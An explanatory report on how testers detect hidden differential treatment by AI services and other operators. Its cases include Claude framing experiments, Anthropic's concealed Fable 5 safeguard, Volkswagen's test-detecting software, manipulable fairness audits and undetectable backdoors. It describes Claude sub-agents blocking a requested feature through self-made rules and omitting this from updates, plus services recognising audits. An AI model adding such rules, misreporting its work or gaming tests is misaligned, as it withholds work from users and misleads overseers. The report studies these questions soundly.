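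Du then raised the time limit to 60 minutes and expanded the study, which had reached 855 sessions by 4 December. According to Zafar, about nine in ten kernels now passed under each framing, which supports Arbus's explanation. Sessions with the unreviewed framing still ran 25% longer and took 22% more turns. Claude again repaired nanoGPT every time, now in 162 sessions.

Du argued from the start that the extra work did not look like sandbagging, or deliberately performing below one's ability. That is reasonable, but a model could also sandbag by wasting time, so the equal pass rates with the longer limit are better evidence. A kernel passes whether it is 1% faster than the original or three times as fast, so the pass rates could be equal even if the kernels differed greatly in speed. The nanoGPT task could not reveal a difference in quality either, because every session succeeded.

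### Why a neutral description matters

None of Du's framings was neutral. This kind of experiment needs a neutral framing that is about as long as the suspicious one but contains nothing that could plausibly trigger a hidden rule. Without it, a tester cannot separate the effect of the framing's subject from the effect of adding a sentence. The invented results below show the problem.

| Sentence added to the task | Success rate |
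|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| "The office will move to a new building next spring." | 84% |
| "This code will become training data for a new model." | 83% |

Adding a sentence about training data to the plain task lowers the success rate by seven points. Adding an irrelevant sentence lowers it by six, so at most one point of the drop is due to the mention of training data.

Llama's reaction to the biographies suggests that this can happen with real models, since even a flattering biography lowered its score on the science questions by more than 20 points. A sentence can also have a large effect because it is relevant. Telling Claude Fable 5.2 that it owned the code made it far more likely to merge duplicated code, which was presumably a sensible response. Likewise, "No human will review this" could lead a conscientious programmer to check everything twice. Claude's extra turns fit that explanation,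 which Du suggests as one possibility.

*CompAIssionate Other* (2026), an audit of how models respond to people in distress, has better controls. It puts one sentence, such as "I'm Muslim" or "I'm trans", before an otherwise unchanged post. It tests nine marginalised identities, four majority identities such as White and Christian, two roles that reveal neither kind ("student" and "teacher"), and the original post with nothing added. Comparing "student" with the original post shows the effect of disclosing anything at all. Comparing "Christian" with "student" shows the effect of mentioning a religion, and comparing "Muslim" with "Christian" shows the effect of which religion it is.

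Du's expanded study partly fills the gap with a fourth framing, in which Du told Claude that the code would become training data but that a staff engineer would review every line and sign off by name. These sessions were slightly shorter, but not significantly. Extra words and a mention of training data therefore do not seem to be enough to make Claude work longer, and the absence of review is the more likely cause. The fourth framing is not neutral, though, because the promise of a careful review could also change Claude's behaviour. Du also never told Claude that code for some ordinary purpose would go unreviewed, so the extra effort may have nothing to do with AI development.

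It is better to use many neutral sentences than one, because a single sentence might have an odd effect of its own. Suppose a tester tries 20 neutral sentences and one suspicious sentence, and the suspicious one has the lowest success rate. If it were no different from the others, it would have a 1 in 21 chance, or 4.8%, of coming last. This calculation treats each sentence as one observation, so it accounts for the ordinary effects of wording, unlike a comparison of thousands of answers to just two sentences.

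### A stronger design

A stronger version of Du's experiment would vary the purpose and the review separately. Many kernels are useful in both language models and weather forecasting, so the tester could describe the same kernel as part of either. The following results are invented.

| Stated purpose | An engineer will review the code | Nobody will review the code |
|---|---|---|
| Training a language model | 88% | 78% |
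| Forecasting the weather | 90% | 86% |

Without review, the success rate falls by ten points for the language model and by four for the weather forecast. Four of the ten points reflect a general reaction to the lack of review. Only the other six, which are specific to unreviewed work on language models, would suggest a hidden rule about AI development.

Such a design needs many sessions because the result depends on four uncertain success rates instead of two. Detecting the six-point difference with 80% power would take about 1,060 sessions in each of the four cells if the tasks were unrelated. Giving every cell the same tasks would reduce that number, but the experiment would probably still need more sessions than the 855 in Du's expanded study.

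The tester should also include a positive control, such as secretly instructing the model in some sessions to write slightly slower kernels. Measuring each kernel's speed, as well as whether it passes, would make the scoring more sensitive. The tester should set time limits long enough that few sessions reach them, and record time and cost separately from quality.

Files the model can read must not reveal the experiment. In Du's first kernel experiment, the checking script contained comments about the purpose of the study. Every framing used the same script, so the comments alone could not have caused a difference between framings, but they might have changed how Claude reacted to a framing. Cornelißen recommends keeping comments and file names neutral.

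The choice of model also matters. Du tested Opus 5.5, but Cornelißen points out that Anthropic had limited the AI research abilities of a different model, Fable 5.2, during training. Opus 5.5 has safeguards that visibly switch some kernel work to the older Opus 5, so the tester should record which model answered each request.

Even with all these improvements, the experiment could miss a rule triggered by the code rather than by its description. All of Du's tasks were recognisably AI development, however they were framed. If Claude worked less well on anything that looked like machine learning, its performance would have dropped equally under every framing, much as a device that recognised video by the size and timing of its packets would slow both of Wehe's replays.

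To look for such a rule, a tester has to compare machine learning with other programming, so the tasks can no longer be identical. The tester can use other companies' models to estimate how much harder the machine-learning tasks are. Suppose Claude succeeds at 80% of ordinary tasks and 60% of machine-learning tasks, while the other models average 80% and 75%. Claude's success rate drops by 20 points and theirs by 5. The larger drop would be a reason for suspicion but not proof, because Claude might simply be worse at machine learning than the other models.

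## User reports and company disclosures about AI services

All of these tests start from a guess about what triggers the differential treatment. Testers often base that guess on user complaints or a company's own documents, which are sometimes enough to settle the question before anyone runs a test.

### ChatGPT's rerouted messages

In late September 2025, some paying ChatGPT users who had chosen GPT-4o noticed that certain replies sounded different, especially when they had written about their feelings. Some of them inspected the data the website sent to their browsers with each reply. The menu still showed GPT-4o, but the data named another model, gpt-5-chat-safety.

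Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT at OpenAI, confirmed on X that the company was testing a system that passed sensitive and emotional messages to GPT-5 or to a reasoning model. The system routed each message separately, so the next reply might come from GPT-4o again. Turley added that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked. OpenAI had announced on 2 September that it would soon route conversations showing acute distress to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had picked. The plan was public, but users who did not ask got no notice when it took effect.

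A change of tone would have been weak evidence, since sampling or a new system prompt could also cause one. The model name in the data was much stronger evidence because it came from OpenAI's side of the exchange, like the second log that EFF had in the Comcast case. Users were lucky to have it, since OpenAI could have left it out. Models are poor at identifying themselves, so asking ChatGPT which model is answering is reliable only if OpenAI's software gives it the right answer. Users also could not tell from their own browsers how many messages the system rerouted in total, and Turley gave no figure.

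### The hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, Anthropic disclosed hidden treatment before any user is known to have noticed it. The disclosure was in the 319-page system card released with Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. A system card describes a model's abilities, risks and safeguards. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the controversial passage, which says that Anthropic had added safeguards that made Claude less effective at "frontier LLM development" (building the most advanced language models). The passage's examples were pipelines for pretraining (the first and largest phase of training), systems that spread training over many computers, and the design of AI chips.

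Fable 5 had other safeguards for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which is training one model on another's answers. Those visibly moved the user to an older model. The new ones would "not be visible to the user", and Fable 5 would go on answering. The card named three methods:

- Prompt modification changes the text that the model receives, for example by adding an instruction that the user can't see.
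- A steering vector is a list of numbers that the operator adds to the model's internal calculations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction.
- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of extra weights, which the operator can switch on for some requests and not for others.

All three are silent degradation, because the named model still answers.

Anthropic estimated that the safeguards would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations each sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguards would have weakened at least about 30% of their requests. If they each sent ten times the average, which is plausible for AI developers, the share would still have been about 3%. Nobody outside the company could check its estimates.

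According to another line in the card, quoted in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Claude would "still respond helpfully to user requests" while the safeguards were active. This is hard to reconcile with methods intended to make its help less effective.

### How people found out

People learned of the safeguard by reading the system card. A reader quoted the passage in *System Card*, a thread on the technology forum Hacker News, 52 minutes after the thread opened. The blogger Jonathon Ready also drew attention to the passage, and Willison passed it on. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* places the statement on page 13, not especially deep in the document, but very few customers read system cards.

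Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* reports instead that researchers noticed Fable 5 quietly sending their requests to a lesser model. This is probably a mistake, since the card ruled out falling back to another model for these requests, and the protest began over the card's wording.

No outside test found the safeguard, but testers had only a few days before Anthropic changed it, so this does not show that a test would have failed. Random requests would have been nearly useless because the trigger was so rare. An AI developer who suspected the right topic would have had a much better chance of detecting it. Anthropic never published how much worse the answers were, but if the safeguard cut the success rate on such work from 60% to 45%, about 170 runs per arm would have been enough to detect the drop, provided that the tester could find equally hard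 tasks that did not trigger the safeguard.

### Objections and reversal

The limit and its secrecy had separate justifications. Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026) still gives the original reason for the limit, which is that Claude could speed up other developers who build powerful systems without matching safeguards. The company admits it is uncertain how severe this risk is. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but a contract does little to stop the people most willing to break it.

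Critics objected to both the limit and the secrecy. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, argued in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that a model that becomes less intelligent without his knowledge is "categorically misaligned". He thought Anthropic was entitled to its visible filters and asked why it had not built one for AI research too. Goldman (2026) collected other reactions in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that AI safety is hype to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic would still use its best model for its own frontier research, which would widen its lead. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, worried about people who develop AI to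 study cancer or Alzheimer's disease.

Understanding AI reports a more technical worry that academics could no longer benchmark Fable 5 properly. Someone who tested it on AI development would have measured the safeguard's effect and published the result as the model's ability.

Late on 10 June, a day after the release, Anthropic announced that it would make the safeguard visible. "We made the wrong tradeoff," it said, and apologised. In a post quoted in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), its developer account explained why the company had hidden the safeguard. According to the post, people can probe a visible safeguard by rewording a request until the notice disappears, so the company has to make it robust before release. Without a notice to test against, the safeguard could be narrower, and Anthropic could release it sooner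 with very few false positives.

The argument is coherent, but it has a weakness that Anthropic did not mention, which is that users don't know to complain when a hidden safeguard wrongly affects their requests. They just see a poor answer, whereas a user whose harmless request triggers a visible safeguard can complain and alert the company to its error. Anthropic could still measure false positives on requests it had labelled itself, but it had given up user complaints, the main outside check on those errors.

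An Anthropic spokesperson warned that, with visible safeguards, ordinary users might also see more false positives while the company refined its classifiers. Fable 5's existing filters were already oversensitive. When a writer at Understanding AI asked the model "What is protein?", the question triggered a downgrade.

Under the new design, Anthropic's apps send a flagged request to the latest Opus model (Opus 4.8 at the time) and notify the user. The API blocks the request by default and returns a refusal category. A tester can count these notices. Suppose the safeguard wrongly flags 2% of ordinary machine-learning requests. A sample of 1,000 would produce about 20 notices, enough to estimate the rate to within about 0.9 percentage points. If the safeguard were hidden and cut success on flagged requests from 60% to 45%, the overall success rate would fall by only 0.3 points, and a tester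 would need about 420,000 runs per arm to detect the drop.

Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusal. Mowshowitz thought the company had legitimate competitive and safety reasons for the limit, and that its serious mistake was hiding it. Anthropic replaced the passage in the card on 11 June and recorded the change in a changelog. Screenshots of the old wording circulated again in November and helped convince people that the practice had never stopped.

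### The accusations of November 2026

On 24 November 2026, Pietro Schirano wrote on X that Claude models would try to sabotage machine-learning research "at every stage". Pearl (2026), in *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'*, notes that Schirano's LinkedIn profile lists past contract work as an engineer at Anthropic. Schirano had become so annoyed that he built an add-on to send machine-learning work to OpenAI's and Google's models instead.

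KIberblick's *Claude als Saboteur?* (2026), an article on a German technology site, describes how a developer known as Astropulse tested the claim on his own project. He compared a model that Claude had trained for 24,000 steps with one that Google's Gemini Neon had trained for only 4,000. Then Jake Kozloski, the head of the matchmaking company Keeper, accused Claude of secretly removing members' skin-tone preferences from the company's software and of sabotaging a model that estimated IQ.

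These people offered several kinds of evidence, some much better than the rest. A genuine screenshot shows that something happened once, but it usually omits earlier instructions and doesn't show how often the same thing happens. Suppose users run a million coding sessions a week, and one in 10,000 contains an innocent blunder that looks deliberate. Users could then take 100 alarming screenshots a week of a model with no hidden rule. Once an accusation spreads, more people look through their old sessions, so the number of reports can jump even if the model has not changed.

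The comparison of training runs has only one run from each assistant. The two assistants may have chosen different data, settings or model sizes. The number of steps can also mislead, because a step is one update of the model's weights and can use any number of examples. For instance, 4,000 steps with 64 examples each cover more examples (256,000) than 24,000 steps with 8 each (192,000). The second attempt may also have benefited from mistakes made in the first. At best, Astropulse's comparison suggests that Claude did worse on his project, which could mean that Claude is worse at this kind of work.

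### Verdicts and apologies from models

Astropulse also had Gemini audit his other projects, and it reported "active decisions" to slow down his tools. Kozloski's accusations came from a Gemini audit too. Such an audit is useful when it points to particular lines of code, since a person can then check whether the code is slow and when it appeared. But it does not show that the slowdown was deliberate, because the same slow code could be a mistake, and Gemini has no more access to Claude's reasons than a human reader does.

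The result also depends on what the user asks, because a model asked to look for sabotage will probably find some candidates in any large project. Suppose such an auditor reports sabotage in 90% of the projects that contain it and in 60% of those that do not. If 2% of projects contain sabotage, a positive report raises the probability for a given project only to about 3%. To measure the false positive rate, the user would have to give the auditor similar projects by people and by other models, with the authors' names removed, and count how often it reports sabotage in them.

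A model's confession is even weaker evidence. Schirano said that Claude would admit "it was a mistake" but never explain it. In *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage*, Breunig (2026) observes that a model will almost always apologise to a user who seems angry, even if its decision was a good one. He suggests testing this by acting angry after a model has done excellent work, which is in effect a negative control. The model produces the apology in response to the accusation, so the apology is not a record of what happened during the task.

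Breunig does see some use in asking a model why it did something odd. The programmer Jesse Vincent does this routinely, and the answer often mentions a stray remark from hundreds of lines earlier. The user can then scroll back and check that the remark is there, without having to trust the model.

### The matchmaking company's logs

Kozloski had better evidence than the others, because he published excerpts from Claude's logs, staff messages and the history of the code. Faisal (2026), in *Dating App CEO Accuses Claude of Secretly Stripping Skin-Tone Preferences*, sets out his timeline:

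- On 15 October, an engineer told Claude to test every preference that members had stated about looks, and named hair colour, eye colour and skin tone.
- On 20 October, the head of machine learning asked for both members' ethnicities to go into the attraction model. Claude agreed.
- About an hour later, a sub-agent (a separate copy of Claude working on part of the task) labelled ethnicity a protected trait and blocked it unless the company's leaders approved. Half an hour after that, another sub-agent extended the block to skin tone.
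- On 22 October, Claude recorded that the restriction would stand unless the head of machine learning objected, then left skin tone out of a shortened update to the leaders. Later that day it told an engineer that skin-tone preferences should stay, while another sub-agent was removing them.
- On 19 November, Claude drafted an update for the leaders which confirmed that all stated preferences were working. It did not mention the exclusions.

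In a test that Kozloski shared, when a member marked light skin and blue eyes as very important, the software discarded the whole entry, including the eye colour. Keeper calculated that this had happened to about 6.5% of the members who had written preferences about looks. Kozloski was still assembling evidence about the IQ model.

If the excerpts are accurate, they show that Claude introduced the restriction after receiving a contrary instruction and did not clearly tell the people who could have overruled it. They would be much stronger evidence than a screenshot, because the order of events would rule out a request from Keeper's own staff. But Kozloski chose the excerpts, and a message he left out could change how they should be interpreted. He offered to show the material to independent researchers by screenshare. Access to the full logs would be better, because researchers could then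 search for such a message themselves.

It is unclear from the logs why the first sub-agent thought of a protected trait. Anthropic might have trained Claude to resist such products, or Claude might have learned to do so from the many texts that warn against using race in automated decisions. Some people on X were uneasy about the very idea of a dating app with racial filters, and an open refusal would have been easy to defend, but it is harder to defend Claude's leaving the exclusions out of its updates.

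### Anthropic's denial and another explanation

Anthropic answered through an employee, Edwin Arbus, who posted on X. KIberblick notes that he wrote "we" although there was no formal company statement. Arbus first told Schirano that Anthropic does not degrade answers about AI research "at serving time" (while the model is answering users). In a longer post on 27 November, he said that Anthropic had not trained Claude to sabotage work. He conceded that the hidden safeguard in June had been a mistake and said that its replacement had always either blocked requests visibly or told users when they were switched to another model.

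Arbus suspected that many of the reports were cases of "overcaution", in which Claude sticks too closely to rules it made for itself during a long task. Keeper's timeline fits this well. Arbus advised users to have Claude list its self-made rules and delete the unnecessary ones, and asked people with complaints to send in their session IDs. The session IDs matter more as evidence, because Anthropic can use them to look up which model and safeguards were active. Outsiders would still have to trust Anthropic's account of its findings.

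An operator's denial is weak evidence on its own, as Comcast's first statements showed. The June episode does not count against Anthropic in quite the same way, because the company had described the hidden safeguard in its own card before anyone accused it. It would be odd for a company to disclose one such measure and then flatly deny another, but the reaction to the first disclosure might lead it to do so.

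Breunig's explanation involves no hidden rule. Users dislike being interrupted with questions, so AI companies build models that make decisions on their own. Those decisions are usually what the user would have wanted on familiar work such as websites, but often are not on unusual work, where the model also makes more of them than anyone can review. When Breunig ran some novel experiments, an offhand remark or a note for later would lead Claude to change several variables in the next run without reporting the changes. He largely solved the problem by writing instructions to try one change at a time and hold everything else fixed.

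He had met similar trouble with OpenAI's GPT and the Chinese model GLM, and even with models whose guardrails had been removed. This is the most useful part of his argument, because a rule Anthropic had hidden in Claude would not affect its competitors' models. But his evidence is still one person's experience, much like the complaints he is answering, and it explains chaotic experiments better than it explains Keeper's logs, where Claude kept to one restriction for weeks. He also points out that none of the accusers he had seen had released complete records or an experiment others could repeat. Du's study, which began that month, was a first attempt at such an experiment.

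### Limits for everyone and limits for some requests

Anthropic disclosed one limit that could explain some of the complaints. In its launch post for the newer model, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company said it had held back certain research skills during training. Fable 5.2 performs at about the level of Opus 5.5 in areas such as writing kernels for AI chips and improving the design of language models. In the post, which Breunig quotes, Anthropic added that the change did not affect programming by agents or traditional machine-learning research, and that the company does not alter these skills while serving the model.

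Training fixes a limit of this kind in the weights, and every customer gets the same weights. Unlike the safeguard in June, it doesn't require the service to detect a request and give a worse answer.

| Case | What gets different treatment | What the user learns at the time |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, September 2025 | Sensitive and emotional messages | The model's name, if the user asks |
| Fable 5, original safeguard | Requests to help build frontier models | Nothing |
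| Fable 5, revised safeguard | The same requests | A notice, or a refusal with a category |
| Fable 5.2, limit from training | No particular user or request; the model itself is weaker in some fields | Nothing in the session, though the launch post describes it |
| Fable 5.2, fallback to Opus 5 | A few topics, such as kernels for certain unusual chips | A notice |

Comparing two accounts would not reveal the limit from training, and neither would changing the stated purpose of a kernel, because the model would be equally weak in both cases. Breunig mentions a benchmark of AI development on which Fable 5.2 scores below GLM-5.3. The limit that Anthropic announced would likely produce such a score, but a hidden safeguard could too. If a test like Du's found that Fable 5.2 wrote worse kernels under one description than under another, that would be evidence against Anthropic's explanation.

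KIberblick notes that Anthropic can't rule out that the limit affects work users consider ordinary machine learning. Anthropic also warns in its documentation that harmless machine-learning requests can trigger the visible refusal. A developer who runs into either problem may reasonably feel singled out, even if everyone who sends the same request gets the same result.

### From a complaint to a test

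Complaints are a good way to find suspected cases of differential treatment. ChatGPT's users discovered the rerouting within days, whereas no auditor could have tried every topic on every model to find it. Complaints also tend to be specific. Kozloski's includes the task, the feature that seems to matter and the behaviour to look for, which is most of what a tester needs for a paired test.

For example, a tester could build a small matchmaking program and ask Claude Code many times to include every preference that members state. The list of preferences would include skin tone in one arm and an innocuous trait, such as hair length, in the other. The tester would record how often Claude dropped that preference and how often its final report mentioned the omission. If Claude dropped it in 30% of the skin-tone runs and 2% of the others, about 23 runs per arm would be enough to detect the difference.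 The tester would also give the same task to other companies' models, because if they dropped skin tone just as often, a rule specific to Anthropic would be an unlikely cause.

The runs would have to be long. If Arbus is right that overcaution develops over long tasks, a test of a few minutes would miss it. Keeper's restriction appeared five days after the first instruction, and applying it took several sub-agents.

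Complaints are a poor guide to how common a problem is, because only people who noticed something post, and nobody counts the sessions in which nothing happened. Keeper's 6.5% is a real rate, but it measures how many of one company's members lost a preference, not how often Claude overrides its instructions. A lack of complaints is also poor evidence of good treatment. The organisations that Fable 5's first safeguard affected would have seen only somewhat weaker answers from a model that was new to everyone.

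Users are also much better at noticing a symptom than at naming its cause, as the complaints about Claude in August 2025 showed. Complainants therefore help testers more by saving evidence than by offering a diagnosis. A later test will need the full log, the exact model name, the settings, any notice of a fallback, and a copy of the project from before the model worked on it.

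## Operators that recognise the test, and the limits of outside access

Even a well-designed test only measures how an operator treats testers. If the operator can tell testers from other customers, it can treat the testers better and keep its hidden rule for everyone else. This evasion can make a discriminating service look fair.

An operator can defeat most tests by recognising only some of the tester's requests. Suppose a hidden rule cuts the success rate from 50% to 40%, but the operator recognises half of the tester's requests and exempts them. The tester then measures a fall to 45%, which takes about 1,560 runs per arm to detect instead of 385. If the operator recognises nine requests in ten, the measured fall is one percentage point, which takes about 39,000 runs per arm. Evasion also has a drawback for the operator, who must give good service to every ordinary customer who looks like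 a tester.

Internet providers could evade Glasnost and Wehe quite easily. Both tools exchange traffic with research servers whose addresses are public, so a provider could exempt those addresses. Researchers have three main defences. Realistic replays look genuine to equipment that reads packet contents, but they still go to the research servers, and the recordings go out of date. Passive data, such as NANO collected, contains no probes to recognise, but it introduces confounders and privacy problems. Testing from many homes and phones makes testers harder to single out, but it depends on volunteers.

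A tester can also look for evasion directly by treating the appearance of a test as the suspected trigger, so that one half of each pair looks like a test and the other looks like ordinary use.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

This kind of comparison exposed Volkswagen. American regulators certified cars in a laboratory, where each car ran on rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's page *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, software in certain diesel cars detected the test and turned the emissions controls fully on only during it. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

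Volkswagen's software detected emissions tests using the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running, according to the violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. A car on rollers can run for many minutes without anyone turning the wheel, which hardly ever happens on a road.

The evidence came from a study of three diesels, a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5. Scientific American reported that researchers at West Virginia University did the study for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit. They drove the cars on public roads with portable instruments attached. Both Volkswagens met the standard in the laboratory, but on the road the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the Passat 5 to 20 times. The BMW mostly stayed within the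 limit, so it served as a negative control. If the instruments or the road conditions had caused the high readings, the BMW's readings should have been high too.

The road tests showed a difference but not its cause. For more than a year, Volkswagen blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions, and carried out a recall that barely helped. CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, an announcement from California's air quality regulator, reports that the company admitted the truth in September 2015, after the regulators demanded an explanation. The regulators had leverage that the university lacked, since they would not certify the next year's diesels until Volkswagen explained the emissions.

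An AI company could look for similar signals, such as an account that belongs to a university, sends questions from a published benchmark, or repeats one prompt hundreds of times without asking a follow-up. The rank-based test avoids this repetition by sending each prompt only once.

### Llama 4 and the Meta Ad Library

An operator that can choose which model testers get does not need to recognise their probes. In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model with public weights, and advertised its second place on LMArena, a public ranking in which visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The ranked model was an "experimental chat version" that Meta had tuned for conversation, not the one that people could download. Users noticed that its answers were much longer and full of emoji. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, said that Meta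 should have made the difference clearer, and changed its rules. The public version ranked 32nd when LMArena added it.

Meta had mentioned the experimental version in its launch announcement, so this was less deceptive than Volkswagen's software, but the effect on anyone who relied on the ranking was similar. LMArena could have avoided the problem by testing the released weights itself.

Meta also appears to have adapted to a test of its advertising. Its Ad Library lets anyone search for current adverts, and Japanese regulators used it to judge how well Meta was dealing with scams. According to internal documents obtained by Reuters (Carrier Management, 2025), staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan used to find scam adverts. The company then ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the scams they returned (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, *Manipulation-Proof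 Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, 2026). Meta's spokesman Andy Stone told The Blaze that there was nothing misleading about removing scam adverts from the library.

Stone has a point, because deleting those adverts presumably protected some people. But if Meta concentrated on the terms regulators searched for, the results no longer showed how common scams were elsewhere. The regulators could have used random search terms and changed them every time.

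### Reasons that a user cannot check

Some services explain their decisions, but these explanations may not solve the problems above, because a service can give a false reason. *The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) compares such a service to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour but tells them that their shoes are wrong.

Suppose a lender refuses Ana because she is 62, but tells her that it rejects everyone who has been in their job for less than two years. Ana started her job last year, so the reason fits. Le Merrer and Trédan proved that a dishonest service can always invent such a reason, and that a single explanation therefore can't be verified. Inventing one is easy, because exactly half of all possible rules that ignore age would give Ana the same decision, and the lender can give any of them as its reason.

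People can detect a lender's lies by comparing their profiles and decisions. If the lender rejects Ana but accepts Ben, who is 40 but matches her in job history and every other permitted respect, no rule that ignores age can explain both decisions. Le Merrer and Trédan call this an incoherent pair and proved that every discriminating rule produces at least one, but such pairs can be hard to find. They trained neural networks on the records of 1,000 German bank customers, then swapped personal details between customers. Changing sex and marital status altered the decision in 0.27% of cases, while changing these together with age, employment and foreign status altered it in 4.25%. At these rates, a tester would need about 106 to 1,700 pairs for 99% confidence of finding an incoherent one. Le Merrer and Trédan give a range of 160 to 2,555, but those figures correspond to 99.9% confidence.

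The proof assumes that the service always gives the same answer to the same input and that the tester knows every permitted feature it uses. A chatbot's answers vary by chance, so one incoherent pair would prove nothing and the tester would need statistical tests. A refusal category, such as the one Fable 5 now returns, is also a single explanation. Users learn what the company says triggered the refusal but can't check it from that one case.

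### Passing an audit and behaving differently

An operator can also answer an auditor's questions truthfully and change its model afterwards. Suppose a lender has 200 applicants from one group. An auditor asks about 100 of them, chosen at random, and the lender approves 50. The lender can later approve any number of the other 100 without contradicting a recorded answer, so the group's overall approval rate could be anywhere from 25% to 75%.

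In *Active Fairness Auditing*, Yan and Zhang (2022) tried to design audits that rule this out. They measured fairness by demographic parity, which compares how often two groups get a favourable decision. An audit is manipulation-proof if, for every model that would give the recorded answers, the difference between the two groups' rates is nearly the same as the auditor measured.

An auditor can make any later change in a company's decisions detectable if it knows the company uses a simple kind of model. For example, if a lender approves everyone above some income and there are 1,000 possible incomes, an auditor can find the exact cutoff in ten questions by halving the range each time. As long as the lender keeps to that kind of rule, it then cannot change any decision without changing one the auditor has recorded.

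Modern models can be very flexible, and Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) proved in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* that if a model can produce any set of answers, no way of choosing questions beats random sampling. Even random sampling gives little protection. If an auditor has asked about 10% of each group and found no gap, the company could switch to a model with a gap of up to 90 percentage points and repeat all its earlier answers. In their experiments, more flexible models generally left more room for manipulation, and they argue that regulators need more than black-box access.

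Auditing remains useful despite the theorem. A random sample measures how the service behaves at the time of the audit, and the company avoids detection only because the auditor stops asking new questions. An auditor who returned unannounced with a fresh sample would have a good chance of detecting the switch.

A company that gives the auditor false answers is harder to deal with. Godinot and colleagues (2026) calculate how few false answers it needs. In an audit of 400 questions, split equally between two groups, changing two answers is enough to hide one percentage point of unfairness. The auditor can include some questions whose true answers it already knows, perhaps because it asked them through an ordinary customer's account. But with five such questions, each with an 80% chance of going unrecognised by the company, the auditor would catch it only about 2% of the time.

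The auditor can also compare the company's answers with examples that independent people have labelled correctly. A company that fakes fairness will then tend to make visible mistakes. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) proves that this check fails if the company knows which examples the auditor has, because it can choose answers that look both fair and accurate. Auditors who rely on public benchmarks are therefore easy to fool.

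Godinot and colleagues' own solution in 2026 was to hide the audit questions inside a larger set:

1. The auditor and the company agree on, say, 2,000 questions.
2. The company answers them all and sends the auditor a cryptographic digest, which prevents it from changing an answer later.
3. The auditor picks 400 at random and fetches those answers by private information retrieval, a technique that hides from the owner of a database which entries someone reads.

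The company does not know which answers matter, so it has to falsify many more. According to their theorem, changing 220 of the 2,000 would be enough to hide the same one-point excess with 95% confidence, and the five known questions would then expose it 37% of the time. However, the theorem gives a sufficient number, not the smallest one. If approval rates are near 50%, a standard approximation suggests that about 85 changes would do, which would lower the chance of detection to 16%, still much better than 2%. The method needs the company's cooperation, so it suits a regulator better than an outsider.

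### Triggers that no questioner can find

All these methods assume that the auditor could, with enough luck, ask a question that triggers the hidden rule. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that a developer can plant a trigger that is practically impossible to find this way.

Their construction uses a digital signature, which anyone can check with a public key but only the holder of a secret key can create. The developer adds a check to a finished model, such as one that approves loans. If certain minor details of an application form a valid signature, the model reverses its decision. Otherwise it behaves exactly as before. Someone with the secret key can adjust an application slightly so that it triggers the reversal. Anyone else would have to forge a signature, so they can't find even one input on which the altered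 and original models differ, even if they can query both. Seeing a few working triggers doesn't help them make a new one.

The proof relies on the standard assumption that nobody can forge signatures in a realistic amount of time. It also requires the triggering inputs to be vanishingly rare in ordinary data, so it doesn't cover most of the differential treatment that people worry about. For example, Fable 5's hidden safeguard responded to a topic, so anyone who asked about that topic could have set it off.

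An operator could hide the trigger from testers with other accounts by adding signatures to chosen customers' requests after the requests reach its servers. Simply marking those customers' accounts would hide it just as well. With either method, the affected customers could still measure their own worse results.

Goldwasser and colleagues showed that, for some simple kinds of model, a backdoor can remain undetectable even to someone who has the weights and the training data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, found that this has a limit when the developer installs a trigger only by labelling training examples. Because the training process learned to recognise the trigger from those examples, a defender with the weights and as many labelled examples can repeat the process and reconstruct the rule. This is little help to an outside tester, who has neither the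 weights nor the labelled examples.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) showed that a user can sometimes neutralise a trigger without finding it. Suppose a service is supposed to multiply numbers by 3 but may be rigged to give a wrong answer for 7. To get the right answer without sending 7, a user can pick a random number, such as 20, ask for the results for 27 and 20, and subtract 60 from 81 to get 21. Multiplication has a structure that makes this possible, but most questions to a chatbot do not.

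### Pooling results from many auditors

An audit is harder to recognise when it is spread over many organisations, because each can use questions from its normal work. But this also lets in participants who secretly work for the company being audited. Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing*, designed a system called AUDITOPUS to deal with such participants.

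Participants keep their questions private and share only counts. For each of two groups, each participant reports how many questions it asked and how many got a positive decision. They then add up the counts and calculate the gap between the groups from the totals. The invented results below show why this differs from averaging the participants' own gaps.

| Participant | Positive decisions, group A | Positive decisions, group B | Gap |
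|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 1 | 9 of 90 (10%) | 1 of 10 (10%) | 0 |
| Hospital 2 | 5 of 10 (50%) | 45 of 90 (50%) | 0 |
| Total | 14 of 100 (14%) | 46 of 100 (46%) | −32 points |

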